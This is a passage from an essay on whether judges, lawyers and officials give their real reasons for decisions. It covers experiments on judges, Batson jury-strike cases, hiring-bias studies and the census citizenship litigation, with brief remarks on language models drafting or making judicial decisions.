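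Using real judges matters a great deal. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn report that 91 elite American law students who decided the same appeal followed the precedent and not their sympathies, the reverse of what the judges had done.

### Precedents that judges may not cite

Judges' written reasons can also leave out a factor that is acceptable elsewhere. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of officially edited Guiding Cases. In a survey of 130 judges in Guangdong, 52 per cent said earlier cases barely influenced them, and another 10 per cent said earlier cases did not influence them at all.

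Liu and colleagues gave the war crimes appeal to 48 Chinese judges on a computer that recorded what they read. Among judges who received the precedent strongly favouring the defendant, 60 per cent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those who received the two weaker precedents. The judges spent 13 per cent of their time on the precedent and 4 per cent on the statute. Most opened the precedent first, but only 29 per cent mentioned it in their reasons.

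Liu and colleagues conclude that Chinese judges work much more like American or French ones than their opinions suggest. The reading times support this, but the 29 per cent who mentioned the precedent were 14 of all 48 judges, so the figure doesn't show how often judges mentioned a precedent that changed their decision. If about a third of the 48 received the strong precedent, and it changed the outcome for about 45 per cent of those, it changed about seven decisions, and all seven judges could be among the 14 who mentioned it. The seven-country study also suggests that the jump to 60 per cent was partly luck.

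Even so, the Chinese judges' silence needn't be deceptive. A judge may have learned from the precedent how to read the statute and then cited the statute, in line with the rules on citation. She would have justified the result in the approved form and left out what had persuaded her. This hurts the losing party, who can't argue that the precedent differed from their case if the judgment doesn't mention it.

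Judges who cite precedents may still leave out how they found them. In *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and affected the wording of their opinions. This is some evidence against the idea that citations are mere decoration, because it shows that an argument a judge happens to read can shape the legal analysis she writes. The experiment doesn't establish that such reading changes who wins.

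### Writing before deciding

Liu points out that the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, so they could not revise the verdict if they found they couldn't justify it in writing. His dissertation tests the effect of writing reasons before reaching a verdict.

In one experiment, 81 Chinese judges read about a poor man who hit and injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The law required him to pay the victim's full losses, which were more than he could easily afford. Fourteen of the 44 judges who gave their verdict before their reasons ordered full compensation (32 per cent), compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote their reasons first (65 per cent). Writing reasons first also lowered judges' average confidence in their decision, from 69 to 56 per cent.

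In another experiment, Liu gave 145 judges the case of a woman whom three men had robbed. She chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or gone too far, which would be manslaughter. In some files, she was also a government official and the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with separately. Liu also varied the procedure. Some judges decided at once, some had to write reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before entering a decision.

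| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe mentioned (years) | Average sentence, no bribe (years) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first removed about three quarters of the bribe's effect on the sentence. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because each cell contains only about 24 judges and the reduction was only marginally significant. In a companion case used as a check, the extra fact was a previous conviction for theft, which Chinese law does treat as grounds for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year whether or not the judges wrote reasons first, so writing didn't simply make them ignore information about the defendant in the file.

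The bribe had less influence on the decisions of the judges who wrote their reasons first, so their legal reasons explained those decisions more fully. These judges may have been no more candid about the bribe than the others. The share of judges who mention the bribe could stay at zero even as the number of decisions with a hidden cause fell.

If a one-minute wait works about as well as writing an essay, the benefit credited to the duty to give reasons probably comes from thinking for longer, and a lawmaker could get it with a less burdensome rule. Nor will the duty produce that benefit if the decision-maker writes the reasons after deciding. For example, a bank officer who refuses a loan on Monday and fills in the notice on Thursday has already had his chance to reconsider.

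Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed psychological research on accountability in 1999, offer an explanation of why timing matters. People who know in advance that they will have to justify a decision tend to think more self-critically, provided they believe their audience cares about accuracy and don't know what it wants to hear. People who learn this only after committing themselves mostly look for ways to defend what they did. Those who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it.

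On this account, telling judges that someone will read their reasons should make a difference only if the readers matter to them. Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their opinions without the judges' names attached, and it made no difference. But students have no power over judges, and an anonymous author has no reputation to lose. Telling judges that an appeal court would read their opinions would have been a stronger test.

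*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four pre-registered experiments on cases where the legal rule conflicts with fairness to the parties. According to Bar-Ilan University's summary of Katz's research, *Judicial Decision Making*, having to write a justification shifted decisions towards the formal rule and away from equity. Liu's result fits this pattern, because the judges who wrote first made the motorcyclist pay in full.

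Whether that is an improvement depends on the case. A judge's resentment of a corrupt official should not affect the decision on whether she acted in self-defence. Mercy towards a poor man whose wife is in labour is harder to dismiss, and Hutcheson would have wanted a judge to feel it. If having to write reasons pushes judges towards results that are easy to express as rules, it may screen out good hunches along with bad ones.

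### Reasons for a decision already made

Writing reasons constrains a judge less if the judge has already decided, because legal argument can support more than one result. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, first confirmed that factors outside the law could sway Chinese judges, then studied how the judges defended the results. They found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalize a biased decision. A reader of such an opinion would see an ordinary legal argument and have no reason to suspect bias.

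The effect may be worse when someone else writes the reasons. In the published version of his experiments, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), Liu replaced one of the studies with a test of delegation, modelled on American judges who have their clerks draft opinions. Delegating the writing reinforced the judges' biases. A clerk told to support a result isn't prompted to ask whether it is right, and reading a fluent draft may make the judge more certain of the decision.

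A court in Shenzhen has now built this order of work into its software. The judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text into the final judgment (Liu and Li, 2025, *How do judges use large language models?*). Liu and Li expect the pattern to last. The model has only the decision to go on, so it can't report what moved the judge, and any faithful explanation has to come from the judge's revisions. In theory, a judge might find while revising that she can't justify the result, but this will seldom happen because language models are good at producing arguments for either side.

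### Politics in the prose

Some of the best evidence that judges resist improper influences concerns their politics. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Dan Kahan and colleagues gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges were as divided along cultural lines as anyone else over issues such as climate change and legalizing marijuana. But cultural values did not influence how the judges or lawyers solved the legal problems. They did influence the public's answers and, almost as much, the students'.

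Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to professional judgment, which develops through legal training and experience and works only on legal questions. This is hard to reconcile with the war crimes appeal, where judges followed their sympathies while students applied the law. But the two experiments tested different influences. Experience may teach judges to set aside their social group's views and also make them more confident about acting on what they think a particular person deserves.

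Real opinions look more partisan. Lu and Chen trained language models to predict, from the opening of an opinion, whether its author was a Democrat or a Republican. They used about 318,000 opinions from the US federal appeals courts between 1891 and 2013, after removing the names of people and places. These courts assign cases roughly at random, so judges from the two parties should write about similar disputes. On a scale where 0.5 is a guess and 1 is certainty, the models' average score rose towards 0.8 after 1950. When Lu and Chen shuffled the party labels and retrained the models, the score fell to about 0.5. A judge's choice of precedents also predicted the judge's party, but much less reliably.

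Lu and Chen call this motivated reasoning, but partisan language can be sincere. A judge who believes courts should read statutes narrowly will say so in opinion after opinion, and a model will learn to recognize that language even though the stated reason is the real one. Predictable prose counts against the formalist idea that judges merely deduce results from rules, but it doesn't show that they are hiding anything.

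When a panel included judges from both parties, the opinions became harder to tell apart by party, in wording and in citations, yet judges dissented more often. Much the same happened as midterm elections approached. Lu and Chen think that judges tone down their written reasoning when others are watching but vote as before. If so, scrutiny makes opinions less informative about what divides the judges. A more innocent explanation for the mixed panels is that a judge who needs a colleague's vote for an opinion will cut the passages that the colleague dislikes.

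By contrast, judges on the shortlist for a Supreme Court vacancy become more partisan in their choice of precedents. Their audience is a president whose preferences are well known, and Lerner and Tetlock's work would predict a shift towards those preferences.

### A language model as the judge

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Saran ran all four versions of the war crimes appeal through GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its decisions followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, like the students' decisions and unlike the judges'. Posner and Saran tried to make its decisions more like a judge's by prompting it to predict how a panel would rule, and even to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their summary of the paper, reports that its answers would mention the sympathetic facts and then reject them as legally irrelevant.

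In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the pattern had held in further experiments. He suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, without access to the motives behind them. That would explain why the law professors' forecast, the students' decisions and GPT-4o's decisions all match what opinions say about how judges decide, when the judges' own decisions don't.

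Posner also warned that the legal arguments a model gives may not be the motivations for its decisions. On this appeal, though, a conventional legal opinion would have described GPT-4o's decision-making more accurately than the judges', because the precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character didn't. GPT-4o could fit that description without any insight into its own workings, because it had learned to decide in the way that opinions describe.

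Posner and Saran don't conclude that the model is the better judge. If experienced judges are generally better at the job than students, departing from the rules for a deserving defendant may be part of judging well. But in that case, judges are leaving some of their best reasons out of their opinions.

### Whether judges owe sincerity

The legal scholar David Shapiro argued in 1987 that judges have a strong duty of candour. He thought written reasons restrain a judge only if she means them, because a judge who is free to misstate her grounds can escape every other limit on what she may do. Suppose one of the American judges had known she was upholding the conviction because the general showed no remorse. If she had written that, the defence could have attacked it as irrelevant to the legal question. By writing about the precedent instead, she would have protected her real ground from appeal.

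Micah Schwartzman defends a narrower duty. He argues that courts owe a public justification to the people they exercise power over, so a judge must sincerely believe that the reasons in her opinion justify the result. She doesn't have to describe everything that led her to it. By this standard, Hutcheson's patent opinion was honest if he believed the argument in it, even though the hunch came first. The Chinese judges who learned from a precedent and cited only the statute would also meet the standard if they thought the statute was enough.

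Judges can meet Schwartzman's standard, since most people know whether they believe an argument. For the same reason, it would have done little to help the unsympathetic defendant. Judges who sincerely accepted their own legal analysis would have fully met the standard, although many of them would have accepted the opposite analysis for a more likeable man.

Mathilde Cohen thinks the law seldom requires officials to state their real reasons, and hers is the better description of current practice. Three appeal judges who agree on a result for different reasons will often sign one opinion, and nobody calls it a lie. An appeal court can also uphold a decision on grounds that the trial judge never gave. Hutcheson knew judges with excellent judgment whose decisions were hardly ever affirmed for the reasons they had written. This system corrects legal errors tolerably well, but it gives a litigant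 almost no way to find out that the judge disliked her.

Judges are stricter about other people's reasons than about their own. When a lawyer's explanation for removing a juror looks suspicious, American law requires the trial judge to decide whether it is the real reason.

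## Race-neutral reasons for striking jurors

Before an American jury trial, the judge and the lawyers question potential jurors. A lawyer can ask the judge to remove someone *for cause*, usually because the person has a conflict of interest or cannot be impartial. Each side also has a fixed number of *peremptory strikes*, which traditionally let it remove people without giving a reason.

In 1880 the Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia law that allowed only white people to serve on juries. Prosecutors could still get much the same result with peremptory strikes, because they often had more strikes than there were Black people on the panel. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965) the Court ruled that a defendant challenging this had to show that the state removed Black jurors in case after case, not just his own. Hardly anyone could do that. As the Court recounts in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019),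 it dropped that requirement in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) and set up a three-step procedure.

First, the defendant points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a prosecutor using most of his strikes on Black jurors. The Court later held in *Johnson v. California* that the defendant needn't show at this stage that discrimination is more likely than not. Second, the prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason for each strike. Third, the judge decides whether that reason is the actual one or a pretext. The defendant wins if discriminatory intent motivated the strike "in substantial part", so a prosecutor who also had other motives can still lose. The Court has since extended the procedure to strikes based on sex, strikes by defence lawyers and strikes in civil trials.

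*Batson* is unusual among duties to give reasons because its third step has a judge rule on whether the stated reasons are the real ones. A lender's denial notice or a judge's opinion normally takes effect without such a ruling.

### Beards and hunches

In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a race-neutral reason for striking a juror need not be persuasive or even plausible at the second step. A Missouri prosecutor had struck two Black men from the jury in a robbery trial, saying that one had the longest hair of anybody on the panel and that both men's moustaches and beards looked suspicious to him. A federal appeals court required a plausible link between a man's hair and his ability to serve as a juror, but the Supreme Court reversed. Even a "silly or superstitious" reason moves the case to the third step, where the judge may disbelieve it.

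Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that a prosecutor could now satisfy the second step by saying that a juror's surname began with S, but not by admitting to a hunch. The rule does seem to penalize candour, because a lawyer who feels uneasy about a juror without knowing why has to find some feature to attribute the unease to.

There is still a good argument for the majority's view. At the third step, the judge is supposed to decide whether the reason is genuine, and a silly reason can be genuine. If judges accepted only sensible reasons, they would be testing whether the strike was justified, and the lawyers best at coming up with sensible reasons would pass. But the argument depends on judges taking the third step seriously, and the Missouri trial judge overruled the objection without explanation.

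The Supreme Court has said that the best evidence of a lawyer's intent will often be the lawyer's demeanour, and that appeal courts should defer to the trial judge who saw it. Watching the lawyer may help a judge catch a liar, but the choice blindness experiments suggest it is much less likely to catch someone who is sincerely mistaken about their own reasons. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in *Batson* that unconscious racism could lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" or "distant" when he would not have seen a white juror that way. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory strikes.

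### Comparing jurors who were struck and kept

*Comparative juror analysis* relies less on impressions. If a prosecutor's reason for striking a Black juror applies equally to a similar white juror he kept, that is evidence of discrimination. The comparison approximates an intervention test because the court checks whether the decision differs when the juror's race differs but the stated reason still applies.

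Comparing a struck juror with a white juror who was kept is only an approximate test, because no two people on a real panel differ in race alone. A prosecutor who says he struck a woman for being young, divorced and nervous can reply that the young, divorced white juror he kept wasn't nervous. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) the Court held that the defendant doesn't have to find an identical white juror, since otherwise he could hardly ever win.

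The method's best-known use is in *Flowers*. Curtis Flowers, a Black man, stood trial six times for the murder of four people at a furniture store in Winona, Mississippi, a town of about 5,000. The same white prosecutor prosecuted him every time.

| Trial | Black jurors the state could have struck | Black jurors it tried to strike | Black jurors seated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Convicted, reversed on appeal |
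| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Convicted, reversed on appeal |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 1 | Convicted, reversed on appeal |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 5 | No verdict |
| 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 3 | No verdict |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | Convicted |

The state tried to strike 41 of the 42 Black jurors it could have struck. (In the third and fourth trials, it used all its strikes and some Black jurors still remained.) The two juries that failed to agree had more Black members than any that convicted. This suggests that the prosecutor stood to gain from striking Black jurors, though it doesn't prove why he struck them.

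At the sixth trial, the state asked the five Black jurors it struck 145 questions, an average of 29 each. It asked the 11 white jurors who served a total of 12. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that a prosecutor can use such questioning to create a pretext. He will probably learn something he can cite against a Black juror if he questions her at length, and nobody will find out that the same is true of the white jurors if he doesn't question them. Comparing the struck jurors with the seated ones is then unreliable, because the lawyer whose honesty is in doubt has controlled part of the evidence.

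The Court had enough evidence to make the comparison for one of the five, Carolyn Wright. She supported the death penalty and had a relative who worked as a prison guard. The state said it struck her partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. Wright had connections to 34 people involved in the case, but three white jurors the state accepted had connections to 31, 27 and 18. The one with 31 connections had served members of the Flowers family at her bank. The prosecutor didn't question any of the three individually about these connections, which is hard to explain if he thought they mattered. He also said that Wright had worked with one of Flowers's sisters, which was false.

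The Court reversed the conviction by seven votes to two, relying on the whole record. It did not say that the questioning, the comparison or any other single fact would have been enough, and it acknowledged that the strike against Wright might have been permissible in a different context. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Wright differed from the white jurors because the furniture store had once sued her over a debt. She had paid it off, and the lawsuit was 13 years old. Mississippi dropped the charges in 2020.

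Few defendants can offer a court evidence from six trials. With only one panel, four strikes out of five against Black jurors might be discrimination or chance, so the court has to rely much more on comparing the jurors who were struck with those who were accepted.

### The prosecutors' own notes

Timothy Foster had better evidence than a comparison. A Georgia jury sentenced him to death in 1987 for murdering an elderly widow, after prosecutors had struck all four of the remaining Black jurors. Years later, he used the state's open-records law to get 103 pages of the prosecution's file. On four copies of the jury list, someone had highlighted the Black jurors' names in green. One of the prosecutors had also written a list headed "definite NO's", and the first five of its six names were those of the five Black jurors who had qualified to serve. (The judge excused one of them before the strikes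 began.)

The lead prosecutor, Stephen Lanier, had given the trial judge 11 reasons for striking one of the women on that list, Marilyn Garrett, including that she looked at the ground, gave curt answers, was divorced and was too young. He had also written a detailed account of how he had considered keeping her and decided against it only on the last morning. The trial judge accepted all this. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016) the Supreme Court agreed that the reasons seemed reasonable on their face, but found that the record contradicted many of them. The list showed that Lanier had never been undecided about Garrett. She was 34, and he had declined to strike eight white jurors under 36. He had also kept three of the four white jurors who were divorced.

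Lanier's reasons for striking another Black juror, Eddie Hood, changed over time. At first, the "only thing" that concerned him was that Hood's son was about the same age as Foster and had been convicted of theft. At a later hearing, "the bottom line" was that Hood belonged to the Church of Christ, whose members Lanier thought reluctant to impose the death penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court showed that neither reason holds up well. Hood said that the defendant's age would not affect his choice of sentence, but Lanier kept a white juror who had a 17-year-old son and said that it probably would. Hood's son had stolen hubcaps from a parked car, an offense Lanier had described as "basically the same thing" as the charge against Foster. The file contained a note that the church left the death penalty to each member's judgment, followed by the words "NO. No Black Church."

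Georgia argued that the prosecutors had tracked prospective jurors' race to defend themselves against accusations of bias, since the Court had decided *Batson* only months before the trial. A duty to explain strikes does give even an honest office a motive to keep such records, but that motive doesn't explain a list of "definite NO's". The Court also pointed out that the state hadn't made this argument in the preceding decades of litigation.

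These notes were better evidence than anything Lanier said in court because they were not written for a judge. Finding them was also lucky. Foster won 29 years after his trial, and he would probably have lost if the prosecutors had not written their opinions down.

### Swapping the jurors' race

Courts examine only the strikes that someone challenges, so court cases can't show how often race influences a strike without appearing in the stated reasons. Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, ran an experiment with about 200 college students, law students and practising lawyers. Each played the prosecutor in the trial of a Black man and had one strike left for two jurors. The first was a journalist who had written about police misconduct. The second was an advertising executive who distrusted statistics, a problem for the prosecution, which had forensic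 evidence. Photographs showed one juror as Black and the other as white, and the researchers swapped the photographs for half the participants.

Participants struck the journalist 77 per cent of the time when he was Black and 53 per cent when he was white. For the executive, the figures were 47 and 23 per cent. According to the law review article *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, when participants were required to explain their choices, 96 per cent gave either the journalist's familiarity with police misconduct or the executive's scepticism about statistics as their most important reason, and they rarely cited race.

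These figures put a limit on the mention rate. As with the judges in the war crimes appeal, the gap between the groups gives a minimum: at least 24 per cent of participants would have struck a different man if the photographs had been swapped. At most 4 per cent gave race as their main reason. Even if race swayed all of those people,

mention rate (as main reason) ≤ 4 / 24 ≈ 17 per cent

This ignores sampling error. It also leaves out anyone who mentioned race as a lesser reason, though few did.

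A judge at *Batson*'s third step would have been unlikely to catch these strikes, because each reason was true of the juror and relevant to the trial. Comparing the jurors would not have helped either. The white man had a different flaw, so the participant had not kept a white juror with the same trait.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often race decides a real strike. Sommers and Norton gave participants a close choice between two flawed jurors, which race could easily decide, and most participants had never selected a jury. The experiment is better evidence about the reasons lawyers give. If race does decide a close choice, a lawyer will usually have a respectable reason available and will give it.

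### Criteria that follow the candidate

Hiring experiments help show how this happens. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), Norton, Vandello and Darley asked people to choose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the files gave only initials, 76 per cent of participants chose the better-educated candidate. When the better-educated candidate was a man and the other a woman, 75 per cent chose him, but when the better-educated candidate was a woman, only 43 per cent chose her.

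The participants' stated criteria shifted to match. About half ranked education above experience when the files gave initials (48 per cent) or when the man had more education (50 per cent), but 22 per cent did when the woman had more education. A single participant's explanation would look like a reasonable view about what construction companies need, so the bias is visible only when one compares the groups.

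Uhlmann and Cohen found the same pattern in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They described a male or female candidate for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. Participants saw the same strengths in the man and the woman but changed their view of the job. On average, they rated education as more important when the man was educated (8.27) than when he was not (7.07), but they did not adjust the criteria this way for the woman.

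In a further study, Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants commit to their criteria before learning the candidate's sex, which eliminated the discrimination. This indicates that the shifting criteria helped cause the biased choices and did not merely excuse them afterwards. It also fits Liu's finding that Chinese judges were less influenced by an irrelevant bribe if they wrote their reasons before deciding.

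A court could try something similar by requiring lawyers to file their criteria before they question the panel. Lanier could not then have changed his reason for striking Hood from Hood's son to Hood's church. But the remedy would be weaker in court than in the laboratory, because a lawyer knows in advance roughly how a criterion will divide the local population. A prosecutor could commit to striking everyone who distrusts the police, apply that rule consistently to both races, and still remove most of the Black jurors.

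### How often courts reject the reasons

*Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020), a study led by Elisabeth Semel of Berkeley's Death Penalty Clinic, examined 683 decisions by California's intermediate appeal courts between 2006 and 2018. Prosecutors had struck Black jurors in nearly 72 per cent of these cases, Latino jurors in about 28 per cent and white jurors in 0.5 per cent. The courts found a *Batson* error in 18 cases, or 2.6 per cent. California's Supreme Court had found error in 3 of the 142 cases it reviewed over three decades.

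The figures show that a California prosecutor who gave a neutral reason for a strike and persuaded the trial judge was very unlikely to lose a challenge to it on appeal. They don't show that 97 per cent of the challenged strikes were discriminatory. Trial judges may have stopped some of the worst strikes, which would then never reach an appeal, and defence lawyers raise weak claims along with strong ones.

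The North Carolina figures are harder to explain innocently. *A Stubborn Legacy* (Grosso and O'Brien, 2012) examined jury selection in 173 death penalty cases and found that prosecutors struck 52.6 per cent of eligible Black jurors and 25.7 per cent of all others. A large gap remained after the study accounted for other differences between the jurors, such as reservations about the death penalty. Yet *Thirty Years of Disappointment* (Pollitt and Warren, 2016) found that the state's appeal courts had decided 114 *Batson* claims on the merits and never found that a prosecutor who gave a reason for striking a minority juror had discriminated.

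At a training course in 1995, North Carolina prosecutors received a one-page handout titled "Batson Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives", which listed reasons for striking a juror, such as dress, attitude and body language. A lawyer could use the list to put a real impression into words, but could just as easily use it to supply a neutral reason when they had none.

The Supreme Court returned to the third step in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026). A Mississippi prosecutor had struck four of the five Black potential jurors in Terry Pitchford's murder trial. He said that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young, unmarried father. The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on to the defence's strikes without deciding whether any of the reasons was real. When Pitchford's lawyers raised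 the matter again, the judge said their objections were already clear in the record. Mississippi's Supreme Court then held that Pitchford had waived the argument that the reasons were pretexts.

On 28 May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this holding was unreasonable, because the trial judge had skipped the third step and given the defence no proper chance to argue it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the dissenters that the lawyers had offered only statistics during jury selection and had not compared the struck jurors with white jurors. One of Pitchford's trial lawyers later said she had failed to challenge the reasons as pretextual. Federal courts must also defer to state courts in such cases, and the dissenters thought Mississippi's reading of the record was at least reasonable.

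The ruling came after Pitchford had spent more than 20 years in prison. It confirms that a judge may not accept a strike merely because the stated reason is neutral, but it doesn't make the third step any easier to carry out. The Court did not decide whether the prosecutor had discriminated.

### Rules that do not depend on motive

Several states have stopped relying on judges to discover a lawyer's motive. In 2013, Washington's Supreme Court noted that in more than 40 cases, the state's appeal courts had never reversed a conviction because a trial judge wrongly rejected a *Batson* challenge. In 2018 it adopted General Rule 37. Lawyers must still explain a strike when the other side objects, but the judge has to disallow it if an objective observer *could* view race or ethnicity as a factor. This observer knows that unconscious and institutional bias, as well as deliberate discrimination,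 have kept people off juries. The judge doesn't need to find that the lawyer discriminated on purpose or that the stated reason is false.

Rule 37 also lists reasons that are presumed invalid because they have historically been associated with discrimination in jury selection. They include that the juror distrusts the police, is close to someone who has been arrested, lives in a high-crime neighbourhood or receives state benefits. A lawyer who wants to rely on a juror's demeanour must say so promptly, so that the judge or the other side can confirm the behaviour.

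California passed a similar law in 2020, now section 231.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure. It has applied to criminal trials since 2022 and to civil trials since January 2026. The judge must disallow a strike if there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would view race, sex, religion or another listed characteristic as a factor in the strike. The law defines "substantial likelihood" as more than a mere possibility but less than more likely than not. Its list of presumptively invalid reasons is longer than Washington's and includes the juror's neighbourhood. A lawyer can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the reason is unrelated to the juror's group and bears on the juror's ability to be fair. Appeal courts decide the question afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge.

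Under these rules, as under the effects test that federal credit law abandoned in July 2026, a person can win without proving what someone else was thinking. The rules also remove an obstacle for judges, who may hesitate to uphold a *Batson* objection if it means calling a lawyer they see every week a racist and a liar.

The clearest evidence of an effect comes from appeals. Washington's courts had never reversed a conviction on this ground before the state's reform, but have since reversed several. In *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022), the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because an objective observer could have viewed race as a factor in strikes against an Asian woman and a Latino man. California's appeal courts have also reversed convictions under section 231.7, including in *People v. Uriostegui* (2024). Connecticut and New Jersey have adopted similar rules. But reversals mainly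 show that the new standard is easier to meet. To show that juries have changed, researchers would need to compare the people on jury panels with those struck from them, before and after each reform.

Prosecutors rightly object that some of the listed reasons are honest and relevant. A juror who believes that police officers routinely lie may well discount their testimony, whatever the juror's race. A lawyer can still ask the judge to remove such a juror for cause, but has to show that the juror can't be impartial. Lawyers may also learn from the lists which reasons to avoid. A prosecutor who can no longer cite distrust of the police might cite the juror's job instead, and the judge would have to recognize this as a substitute. The objective-observer standard is meant to deal with that, but it gives judges little guidance on borderline strikes and may lead them to disallow some that had nothing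 to do with race.

Arizona went further and became the first American state to abolish peremptory strikes in all trials, from 1 January 2022. Parliament had abolished them in England and Wales by a law of 1988. Abolition removes the need for lawyers to invent reasons for their strikes. Arizona's Supreme Court also encouraged longer questioning of jurors, so that lawyers could find grounds for removing people for cause. The effect on Arizona's juries is hard to measure because the change came while the courts were still recovering from the pandemic, which had affected who turned up for jury service.

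Many trial lawyers, including defence lawyers, oppose abolishing peremptory strikes because they rely on them to remove jurors who are biased but won't admit it. A judge who doubts a juror's impartiality usually asks the juror whether she can set her opinions aside, and tends to keep her if she says yes. The experiments on self-knowledge give little reason to trust her prediction about what will influence her decision. If peremptory strikes were abolished, courts would no longer need lawyers' unreliable explanations for them, but would depend more on jurors' assessments of their own impartiality.

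## Government agencies and the census citizenship question

*Batson* requires a judge to decide whether a lawyer's stated reason is the real one. By contrast, courts that review the decisions of American government agencies usually refuse to ask whether officials meant the reasons they gave, although they hold the agency strictly to those reasons.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency passes this test if it examined the relevant evidence and satisfactorily explained how the evidence led to its choice. The court doesn't ask whether another choice would have been better.

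### Reasons with a date

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts can uphold an agency's order only for the reasons the agency gave when it issued the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganizing, saying that earlier court rulings on managers' duties required this. The Court read those rulings differently and would not let the SEC's lawyers defend the order on any other ground. The SEC then issued the same order with reasons drawn from its own experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

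An appeals court can uphold a trial judge's ruling for reasons the judge never gave, but *Chenery* bars courts from upholding an agency's decision that way. The difference makes sense because Congress gives many policy choices to agencies, and a court that supplied a better reason would be making the choice itself.

Later cases barred reasons that first appear in litigation, which lawyers call *post hoc rationalizations*. In *Overton Park* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without explaining why, and the Court would not accept sworn statements written for the lawsuit as a substitute. In *State Farm* (1983), it refused to consider reasons that government lawyers offered on appeal for dropping a car safety rule. The term refers only to when a reason was given, and timing alone does not show whether the reason was the real one.

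Courts also presume that officials did their jobs properly. Lawyers in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how much of the record he read, and whom he consulted, before fixing fees at a stockyard. The Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer, any more than a judge would. *Overton Park* left an exception for cases with a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

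### The search for a rationale

The exception finally mattered in the US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done for more than half a century. The count determines each state's seats in the House of Representatives and affects its share of federal funding. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would lower response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent.

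The only reason Ross gave in his memo was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data in December 2017 to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting.

When New York and others sued, the government produced a record that included the Justice Department's letter. The government soon added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial court then ordered the government to complete the record, which added more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

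The documents and later testimony showed that Ross started work on the question about a week after taking office, but gave no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director didn't know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". He tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When those attempts failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add the question without a request from another agency.

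Commerce staff suggested that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division could request the citizenship question, but the division showed interest only after Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross contacted the Attorney General. The letter requesting the question drew heavily on contributions from Commerce. The Justice Department then declined to discuss with the Census Bureau other ways of getting the citizenship data.

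The Court held 5–4 that adding the question was a reasonable choice and that Ross had reasonably explained it. A different 5–4 majority held that the explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts was the only justice in both majorities, according to Willamette Law Online's summary of the case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

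The Court accepted that agency heads may take office with firm preferences and look for legal support for them, and that a decision can have unstated reasons alongside the stated ones. It objected that the only reason Ross gave didn't explain his decision. The Court didn't say what his real reason was or forbid the citizenship question. The government could have tried again with a better explanation, as the SEC had, but gave up because it had to print the census forms.

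The way Ross's staff searched for a justification resembled an intervention test, though nobody ran an actual one. They looked in one agency after another and considered doing without an agency request altogether. The decision stayed the same throughout, as one would expect if the justification wasn't its cause.

### Whether courts should look behind an adequate reason

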